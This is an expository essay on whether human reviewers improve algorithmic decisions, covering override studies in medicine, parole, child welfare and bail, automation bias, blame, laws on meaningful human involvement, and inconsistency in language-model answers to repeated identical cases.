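In a randomised trial published in 2025, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors five written cases that required decisions about treatment and further tests. They let a random group use GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it. Doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, although the estimate was imprecise enough that either could have been several points better.

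The doctors in that trial had no private information. A written case contains everything its author thought relevant, so a doctor can't notice that the patient is frightened or hasn't been taking his pills. The trial shows AI can help doctors with such decisions, but it isn't a fair test of what they would add at the bedside.

### Parole officers in Georgia

Unlike hiring managers, parole officers should know the people they make decisions about and be able to find out how they get on. Georgia gives each person released on parole a risk score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 5 means standard supervision, 6 to 8 means high, and 9 or 10 means specialised. The officer can choose a stricter or more lenient level.

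In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to one of the boundaries. Officers overrode the recommendation in 26% of these cases, choosing stricter supervision for 1,254 people and more lenient supervision for 941.

| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
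| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose more lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

Assamidanov and Powell estimate that stricter overrides were associated with a fall of about five percentage points in new arrests, after adjusting for age, criminal record, parole conditions and other recorded facts. More lenient overrides made no significant difference.

Taken at face value, this is good evidence of the officers' skill. If closer supervision prevented crime equally well for everybody, people who received less of it should have been arrested more often. The officers seem to have added supervision where it helped and removed it where it wasn't needed, which would save the agency time without endangering anyone.

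But the officers chose whom to treat differently, and the people they chose may already have been different. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers reserve strict supervision for people who are more dangerous than their scores suggest, so the true benefit would be even larger than they estimate. Their own figures cast doubt on this. People who received stricter supervision had more previous arrests for violence, but they had fewer for drugs and property crimes and were about a year older. Because the study counts any new arrest, however minor, this group may have been less likely to be arrested again whatever the officers did. Adjusting for criminal records reduced the estimated benefit from 8.0 to 6.0 percentage points, and unrecorded differences could account for some of the rest.

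Assamidanov and Powell report that parolees were assigned to officers effectively at random, so they could have compared the outcomes of parolees whose officers often override with those of parolees whose officers seldom do, much as Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges. Their main estimates instead compare people who received an override with people who didn't, and random assignment of officers does little to rule out other differences between those two groups.

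A parole officer's override changes how much supervision someone gets, which may affect whether he commits another crime, whereas a radiologist's override doesn't affect whether the patient has the condition. Even if stricter parole overrides did reduce crime, the officers might not have identified anyone the algorithm had misjudged. To find out, Georgia would have to give extra supervision to a random group of people with the same scores and see whether it helped them as much as it helped the people the officers picked.

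### Call screeners with faulty scores

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a more direct way to see whether people recognise an algorithm's mistakes. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener at the county's child welfare agency decides whether to investigate. The screener hears the caller's account, can look up the family's records, and usually sees a risk score, which estimates how likely it is that the county will have to remove a child from home. If the score is high enough, the screener can't decline to investigate without a supervisor's approval.

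For a time, the software calculated some of these scores from incorrect inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores the screeners saw with the correct ones. The screeners changed their behaviour when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

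They could do this because the fault had not affected all the information they used. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, explains that the miscalculated inputs concerned families' previous contact with the agency, and that the screeners could see the correct information in the agency's data systems. This made their errors largely independent of the fault. A radiologist looking at the same confusing X-ray as the algorithm does not have this protection.

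This is the clearest evidence that human reviewers can act as the fail-safe Kahneman had in mind, but it covers only one kind of error. The study compares the faulty scores with those the same algorithm would have produced from correct inputs. It shows that screeners partly made up for a broken algorithm, but not that they could improve on a working one. It also can't show whether the children were safer as a result.

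*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) later compared four years of the county's screening decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 9% under the screeners and would have been 20% under the algorithm. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at a family's whole situation and made allowances for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

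Whether the smaller gap was an improvement depends on why the algorithm scored Black children higher. If public agencies had watched their families more closely and so recorded more about them, the screeners were correcting a form of discrimination. If some of those children were in greater danger, the screeners may have left them without help. The county can't easily find out, because nobody investigates the families who are screened out.

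Overrides don't always reduce racial disparities. Riley's *Overriding (In)justice* (2024) contrasts the child welfare findings with research on bail, where judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants and disadvantaged Black and Latino ones. The effect seems to depend on who overrides which algorithm, so an agency can't assume its staff will behave like the screeners in Allegheny.

Riley also interviewed people who prepare risk scores for the courts, and her findings suggest that official records miss some overrides. In Virginia, a pretrial officer who disagrees with the tool's recommendation can override it by recording a reason. But officers also influence the score through the facts they enter, such as whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer told her that he counts a job whether or not the person pays tax on it. A stricter officer could give the same defendant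 a higher risk score, and no record would show that the two officers had disagreed.

### Across a hundred experiments

The studies so far cover only a few workplaces and may not be typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and the middle of 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians would usually call small.

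Within this average, adding the AI tended to improve people's results further where they were already better than the AI, but adding people tended to worsen the AI's results where it was better. This is to be expected, since a better algorithm is harder to improve by overriding it.

Combinations of humans and algorithms tended to fall short when people had to choose between options, as judges, radiologists and call screeners do, but did relatively well when people had to create something, such as a piece of text.

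The standard in this comparison is demanding, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its software would do better alone. A hospital that can't tell might reasonably use both. The experiments also predate today's far more capable AI systems, so the number of tasks in which people make the AI's results worse has probably grown, unless people have improved as much at recognising its remaining mistakes. An average over many ordinary cases also reveals little about rare ones. Most experiments don't give people a decisive fact that the AI lacks, so they can't show how a reviewer would use one.

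### When reviewers improve on the algorithm

The table compares the main studies on three conditions that might make overrides more successful.

| Field | Does the reviewer have private information? | Is there feedback? | Are human and algorithmic errors independent? | Did overrides help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | A little, from a report and a short hearing | Only about people who are released | Not measured | Not for about 90% of judges |
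| Hiring for service jobs | Yes, from interviews and CVs | Little, as managers rarely supervise the people they hire | Not measured | Probably not: managers who made more exceptions had worse results |
| Chest X-rays | Yes, from the clinical history | Often none, as many conditions have no definitive test | No, both depend on the same image | Not on average: radiologists were no more accurate with AI than without it |
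| Parole in Georgia | Probably, from contact with the parolee | Yes, as officers supervise the people they assess | Not measured | Possibly, but officers chose whom to treat differently |
| Child welfare in Allegheny County | Yes, from the call and the family's records | Limited, as nobody investigates calls that are screened out | Largely, for the faulty scores | Yes for faulty scores, but unknown for correct ones |

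Private information alone does not ensure good overrides. Radiologists had plenty of it, and it improved their assessments, but they combined it badly with the algorithm's advice. Hiring managers probably gave too much weight to interviews. The call screeners had an easier task because they could look up a fact and see that the score didn't fit it. This matches Dawes's conclusion from much older research that people are better at finding the relevant facts than at combining them.

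The case for independent errors is plausible but weak. It rests on the contrast between radiologists, who work from the same image as the algorithm, and call screeners, who could consult records unaffected by the fault, but the two groups differ in many other ways. The evidence on feedback is weaker still. Parole officers are the only group in the table with good feedback, and their success may come from the people they chose to supervise more closely. None of these studies tested whether feedback helps by giving it to some reviewers and withholding it from others.

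Researchers using different methods in courts, firms and laboratories have found that people with free discretion tend to make a good algorithm's decisions worse. It is much less certain that reviewers improve decisions when they act on a specific fact they can check, because there is less direct evidence. The best example comes from one software fault in one county, where the people who corrected for it had the right records in front of them.

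## Whether the reviewer really decides, and who answers for the result

The call screeners in Allegheny County looked at families' records and rejected risk scores that didn't fit those records. An official who works like this can explain her decisions and can fairly take the blame if she was careless. But an official with the final say can also approve whatever the computer recommends. Claimants can then complain to her, but she can't explain the decision because she had no reasons of her own for it, and disciplining her won't improve the next recommendation. The argument from accountability therefore supports giving humans the final say only if they exercise judgement.

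Green argued in 2021 that agencies can't count on this. Since then, researchers have measured more directly what reviewers do when the advice is wrong, and what they stand to lose by rejecting it.

### When the AI stops working

One way to measure automation bias is to make a machine fail on purpose. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. For each recording, the participants saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system. The team told them the system had been 96% accurate in testing.

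The team had edited the recommendations so that each block of ten was worse than the one before. Nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the doctors were correct only when they overrode the system. They therefore overrode 58% of the recommendations and accepted 42%. Tossing a coin would have given them 50%, and a doctor who realised that the system was always wrong could have scored 100% by always giving the opposite answer.

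Half the doctors had to record their own answer before they saw the recommendation. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it showed how accurate they were without help, which stayed about the same throughout the experiment. In the last block, their final answers were only 52% accurate, worse than their first ones. The system was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so any doctor who switched to agree with it gave up a correct answer.

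Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight. People working with the AI should either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than people working without it. When the system was good, the doctors failed the first test, scoring 81% to its 90%, so their overrides must have created more mistakes than they corrected. When the system got worse, they outperformed it but failed the second test because they did worse than doctors working without it.

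After the experiment, only six doctors mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the team asked about changes in it, only 18 said they had noticed. The doctors' average trust in the system fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Those who answered first also became less confident in their first answers, though these were no worse than before. Some doctors seem to have responded to disagreement with the system by doubting themselves.

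The experiment was harsher than most hospital work. The doctors had no patient to examine and no notes to read, so they lacked the independent records that helped the Allegheny screeners. A real system is also unlikely to drop from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. But a failure that large should have been easier to spot than a small one, and the last block contained an extra clue because the sound waves shown on screen came from a different recording.

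Experience made no difference to the heart-sound results, but it did in an earlier mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The very experienced radiologists could probably have rated most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly without the bad advice.

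### How often officials override

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know which of an algorithm's recommendations were wrong, but they can count how often officials reject them. In 2014, Poland began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the algorithm used 24 facts about each person, including age, sex, disability and answers to a computer-based interview. It put about 30% of people in the third group, and job centres offered them very little help.

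The government originally meant the algorithm to advise, and clerks kept the final say. Early statistics suggest they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks lacked the time to think about each case and feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The clerks' agreement didn't reflect much confidence in the algorithm. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the government to change it. The clerks could also easily have known things the score left out. For example, when they asked people what was keeping them out of work, they had to match each answer to one of 22 options.

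Spain's VioGén system, which the Interior Ministry launched in 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. Officers could raise the software's rating but not lower it, and an external audit by the Éticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, found in 2022 that they kept it in about 95% of cases.

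The New York Times described one of those cases in 2024. Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her. The software rated her risk as low, and the officers accepted the rating, although they could have raised it. Seven weeks later he killed her. Her case doesn't prove that officers accept the rating too often, because some women whom any careful officer would rate as low risk will still be attacked.

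American judges are much less deferential. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied 55 bail judges who received an algorithm's advice. The judges released 67% of the people it advised them to detain, according to the paper's appendix. A 2011 Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for most defendants, and Albright's figures imply that judges rejected that advice slightly more than half the time.

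| Recommendation | Period | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Group for an unemployed person, Poland | Early figures for a system introduced in 2014 | Just under 1% |
| Risk rating for a victim of domestic violence, Spain | Audit published in 2022 | About 5% |
| Release before trial, 55 American judges | 2016–2019 | 12% |
| Detention before trial, the same judges | 2016–2019 | 67% |
| Release without money bail, Kentucky | 2011–2013 | About 54% |

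The override rate limits how many of an algorithm's mistakes reviewers can correct. If the Polish algorithm put one person in ten into the wrong group, clerks who overrode 1% of its results could have corrected at most a tenth of its mistakes. But a low rate can also reflect an accurate algorithm. If VioGén's rating were right 95% of the time, an officer who made no mistakes would override only 5% of its ratings.

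A high override rate can also be hard to interpret. Before Kentucky's law took effect, judges released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law then recommended release without money bail for all of them, and they made up 90% of defendants. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing habits would have applied only to people with fewer than 4 points on the state's 24-point risk scale, whereas the legislature set the cutoff at 14. Many of the overrides in Kentucky were therefore probably disagreements about how lenient to be, and we can't infer from them whether the judges had spotted a mistaken prediction.

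Kentucky's judges could also disagree easily. They decided bail over the phone and could reject the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk". A Polish clerk who rejected a result had to worry about her supervisor's reaction. Judges and clerks differ in many other ways, but reviewers may well override very rarely if every override puts their career at risk.

### The moral crumple zone

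In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can land on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot, which couldn't handle those conditions, switched itself off without warning. The pilots were used to letting it fly at that height. In their confusion they made serious mistakes and put the plane into a stall. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed the cockpit and the training.

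The same problem arose in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

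A moral crumple zone is hard to recognise because the person who takes the blame has often done something wrong, as Vasquez and the pilots had. A useful check is whether other people in the same position would have done much better. If a hospital had disciplined one of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment for failing to report that the system was broken, it would have punished her for an omission that 42 of the 48 doctors made. The hospital would have learned more by asking why nobody was monitoring the system's accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers should share the responsibility, because they can track errors across many patients.

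Elish's argument concerns people who are blamed for a machine's failure. A reviewer may also be blamed if she rejects the machine's advice and turns out to be wrong. If she expects more blame for that than for following bad advice, agreeing is safer for her, whatever she thinks of the case.

### Sharing the blame in Kentucky

Albright used the Kentucky law to test whether recommendations affect judges for reasons other than the information they provide. The state already scored defendants on their chance of missing court or being arrested again, and judges could hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high before deciding on bail. From June 2011, the law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring method stayed the same, so if judges used recommendations only as predictions, the new one should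 have made no difference.

Albright also offers a model of why it might. It assumes that a judge cares about her reputation and chooses the option that is likely to damage it less. She demands money bail if

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × blame for detention

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if the judge releases him without money bail, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if she demands money. She expects four times as much blame for misconduct as for detention. Her expected blame is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if she releases him and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if she demands money, so she demands money. If a recommendation to release him halves the blame for misconduct, the expected blame for releasing him falls to 0.4 and she lets him go, even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

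A judge is more likely to be blamed for wrongly releasing a defendant than for wrongly jailing one, because only the first mistake is visible. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If the judge had released White and White had then shot somebody, everyone would have known who let him out, but nobody can show that jailing him was a mistake.

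To estimate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants who scored 13, the highest moderate score, with those who scored 14, the lowest high score. After the law took effect, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant release without money bail to defendants who scored 13. But the gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other. The difference, 6.2 points, is the first estimate of the recommendation's effect.

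That estimate may be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. If some of them hadn't done so before, the law gave them new information as well as a recommendation. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases, and allowing for the rest puts the effect between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges gave this lenient kind of bail to only 16% of people just above the line, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30–40%.

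A second comparison supports this. People charged with minor offences who scored zero had no previous convictions, missed hearings or pending cases. Judges had little need for an algorithm to identify them as low-risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The evidence that judges responded to blame is less direct. Albright didn't observe what they feared, and they may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason. Albright does cite some revealing remarks. Judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A school therapist described the opposite pressure when an algorithm had labelled a patient high-risk: "you're just going to let them go?" After a man released on low bail killed someone, a prosecutor in Milwaukee faced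 calls for his removal, partly because the bail hadn't matched the risk assessment.

Kentucky's legislature may have been glad to take some of the blame. It wanted judges to use money bail less often, and a judge who can point to the law has less reason to jail people only to protect herself. The recommendation therefore partly corrected a bad incentive. But an agency that recommends detention would protect judges who jail people, who already face little blame. Albright notes that when the American immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their own tool, the release rate halved, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

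The Kentucky effect was also smaller in practice than the percentages suggest. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people went to jail or prison. This is compatible with Albright's results, which concern whether judges demanded money, not whether defendants ended up in jail. The same report found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations, so a defendant's treatment still depended heavily on who heard the case.

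### Following the advice before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether public scrutiny makes judges use an algorithm better. Some of the 55 judges in their study faced a competitive election in 2017, and the rest weren't up for election that year. If scrutiny makes people more careful, the judges seeking re-election should have become better at telling good advice from bad as the vote approached.

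Before an election, judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that scrutiny around elections doesn't lead to more effective use of algorithms.

The timing is hard to explain unless the judges were thinking about voters. Defendants had similar risk scores before and after the election, and the algorithm gave the same kind of advice. But before the election, judges could lose votes if someone they released committed a crime during the campaign.

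The finding on misconduct is less certain. Only 17 of the judges were up for re-election, and the algorithm recommended detention in only a fifth of cases, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Even so, a judge who knew which advice was good should have followed it after the election too. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* also found that public scrutiny, along with heavy caseloads, was among the pressures that led judges to use risk scores selectively.

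### A reviewer who always agrees

A reviewer who accepts every recommendation adds no noise, and she treats people with the same recorded facts alike. But she also corrects none of the algorithm's mistakes, so if it wrongly refuses 100 people, she signs all 100 refusals.

Someone who shares Kahneman's view might be content with this, because most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied in their earlier work made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. A court that employed only judges who went along with it might therefore have less misconduct by defendants. But that is a reason to let the algorithm decide and to say so openly. It doesn't justify paying someone to sign the decisions, and if the algorithm decides, the people who chose it are responsible for the result.

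The judges facing re-election were also inconsistent. A high-risk defendant was more likely to go to jail if his hearing fell just before the vote than a few months later. This is occasion noise, and it arose because judges agreed with the algorithm more at some times than at others. An organisation gets an algorithm's consistency only if its reviewers always agree with it, and gets corrections only if they disagree for good reasons, so it gets neither from reviewers who agree when they are frightened.

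When reviewers always agree with the algorithm, complaints about individual decisions go to the wrong person. In Poland, the clerk who confirmed an unemployed person's classification hadn't chosen the 24 facts or the scoring rules behind it. The unemployed also had no right to learn how the algorithm had classified them or to demand that a human reconsider. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that politicians presented profiling as a technical improvement, which hid a change in people's social rights.

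The system's makers finally answered for it. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner objected that the government had decided which data to use, when parliament should have done so by law. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled on the Commissioner's case in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), and AlgorithmWatch reports that it found a breach of the constitution. The government then moved to abolish the scoring system by December 2019. Clerks with the final say had corrected fewer than 1 in 100 results, while the challenge to the rules ended the whole scheme. The challenge took more than four years, though, and did little for people the algorithm had already put in the third group.

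### How the law tests for a real decision

A law that requires human involvement has to distinguish a reviewer who makes the decision from one who only signs off on the algorithm's output. The laws below do this in different ways.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What it asks of the human | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22, EU | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Enough involvement that the decision isn't based solely on automated processing | Since May 2018 |
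| AI Act, Article 14, EU | High-risk uses, such as hiring and access to benefits | Ability to understand, disregard and stop the system | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful human involvement" | Since February 2026 |
| Senate Bill 1120, California | Health insurers' refusals on medical grounds | A qualified clinician considers the patient's own circumstances | Since January 2025 |
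| House Bill 2175, Arizona | Health insurers' refusals on medical grounds | A medical director uses independent judgement | Since July 2026 |
| Privacy regulations on automated decisions, California | Hiring, dismissal, loans and other significant decisions | Understanding of the output, a look at other information, and power to change the result | From January 2027 |

In guidelines they revised in 2018, European data protection authorities tried to stop companies from inventing a role for a human reviewer to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. They wrote that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

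The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test like this to Uber in 2023. Uber had cut off several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and it said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, and held that the drivers had been subject to automated decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If it were not, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score,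 and SCHUFA, which could, would not count as having made a decision.

Under *SCHUFA*, the algorithm's influence matters as well as the presence of a human, so the rate at which reviewers override the algorithm could become evidence in court. If a bank's staff reject 1% of the scores they receive, an applicant can argue that the score determines the outcome in practice. The bank could reply that its staff consider every case and usually find the score right. A court would then need to know what they looked at and how long they took, because a careful reviewer of an excellent algorithm may have the same override rate as a careless reviewer of a bad one.

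Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that a human overseer can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with suitable training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed them in July.

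The heart-sound experiment suggests that Article 14 may not achieve much by itself. The doctors were free to disregard every recommendation, yet they accepted 42% of the recommendations in the block where all of them were wrong. Training and better warnings might help, but the Act doesn't make an organisation prove that its overseers catch mistakes. Green's proposal would require that proof before anyone used the system.

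Britain has moved towards allowing more automation while defining human involvement more carefully. Under the 2025 Act, a decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. When an organisation judges whether involvement was meaningful, it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act permits most automated decisions but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People can still ask for an explanation, give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

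Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for broader protection through a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026). Its recommendations have no legal force, so the 2025 Act still sets the test for human involvement in Britain.

American states have concentrated on health insurance, partly because of reports about how insurers' doctors work. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report. If the report was accurate, a law that required only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing.

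California's law is more demanding. The clinician has to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history, which nobody can do in a second. Arizona's law requires the medical director to use independent judgement and not to rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Both laws apply only when an insurer is about to refuse treatment on medical grounds, so insurers can still approve claims automatically. A similar arrangement would have suited the woman in hospital, because software could have granted her claim but not refused it.

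Laws on dismissal have been harder to pass. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human would have had to look at other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The state's new privacy regulations cover dismissals by businesses subject to them, but their rules on automated decisions do not apply if the business's reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

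The EU has a stricter rule for people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to take any decision to suspend or dismiss them. Companies also may not dismiss or discipline the people who oversee the algorithm for doing that job, which includes overriding automated decisions. Poland's job centre clerks, who feared their supervisors' reaction if they changed a result, had no such protection.

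## Whether algorithms are free of noise

The argument from noise depends on the assumption that an algorithm always gives the same answer to the same case. Kahneman and his co-authors thought this was true of every mechanical rule, from a one-line hiring test to machine learning. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* accepts it for rules that a programmer writes, but not for machine learning, in which a computer derives rules from examples.

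A formula like Burgess's parole score is free of noise, because a prisoner with 16 favourable facts scores 16 every time. Many machine-learning models are also free of noise once their training is over. In Kleinberg and colleagues' bail algorithm, for example, the same facts always follow the same branches of the decision trees. But organisations now also use language models, which can give different answers to the same input. They also retrain their models and rely on staff to enter the facts, and both practices can bring noise back.

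### The same case, asked twice

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes its answer roughly a word at a time. It gives each possible next word a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, as *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* explains. Two identical claims can therefore get different decisions. Some services let users set the "temperature", which controls how often the model picks a less likely word. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely word.

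Commercial language models still vary in their answers to the same prompt when the temperature is set to zero. Outsiders can't inspect the models to confirm why, but rounding is a likely cause. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change when a server handles one customer's request together with others. If two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. A claimant's result could then depend on how busy the server was. This would resemble occasion noise in a tired judge.

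Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether language models answer consistently, using 500 American appeals that judges had decided two to one. They summarised each case, changed the names, and asked each of three models 20 times which side should win, with the temperature at zero. All three models sometimes gave different answers about the same case. A legal expert who compared some of the contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the same arguments.

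Those models date from 2024. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent each of 70 requests to newer models five times on each of two days. Each request asked whether a manufacturer's documents met one requirement for blood glucose meters. One requirement was to test at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In five runs of that request on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times.

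*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) repeated hiring decisions about 191 invented applicants who met only some of a job's requirements.

| Study | Model | Runs per case | Cases in which the decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 500 appeals | Claude 3.5 | 20 | 10.6% |
| | GPT-4o | 20 | 43.0% |
| | Gemini 1.5 | 20 | 50.4% |
| Suzuki, 70 requests, first day only | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 8.6% |
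| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 15.7% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 0% |
| Gao and Jiang, 191 applicants | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2.6% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the models. A case counts as changed if even one run differs, so more runs reveal more changes. A case in which 19 of 20 runs favour the same side counts as changed, even though two runs picked at random will differ only one time in ten. The hiring models also look steady partly because they rejected nearly every borderline applicant. When Gao and Jiang applied a lower pass mark to the same scores, the share of applicants whose result changed rose to 7.9% for GPT-5.5 and 7.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

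Language models also vary in the medical advice they give. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six models four hospital cases of a kind that doctors disagree about, five times each. Some models gave the opposite recommendation in two of the five runs, for instance on whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. Only OpenEvidence, a system trained on medical literature, never changed its recommendation.

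Systems that act in several steps have more chances to produce different results from one run to the next. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran small language models five times on each patient task. At a temperature of 0.7, a Llama model ordered something in at least one run of 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of those tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the rates may not apply to a hospital's system.

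Models are more consistent when the answer is clear. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), several models chose the same option on all three runs for each of 1,273 questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that one model changed 2.9% of its verdicts over five passes, always where it gave a probability close to 50%. This pattern keeps total noise down, but the remaining noise affects borderline applicants and claimants, whose cases are the hardest to decide fairly.

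Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, Suzuki, and Landon and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same cases repeatedly, so their results can't show whether language models are noisier than people.

Language models also react to details that shouldn't matter. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models pairs of résumés in which one was stronger. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. This bias towards the second position is consistent, but it adds noise to the applicants' results if chance decides which résumé comes second.

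Roy and colleagues also changed only the names on résumés, to compare surnames associated with disadvantaged Indian castes and tribes with other surnames. They found no significant difference on average, but some individual scores changed a lot. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same IT résumé a score of 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy", while some other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The team chose these examples after seeing the results, so they may be unusual. Still, an audit for discrimination that compares only group averages would miss such differences.

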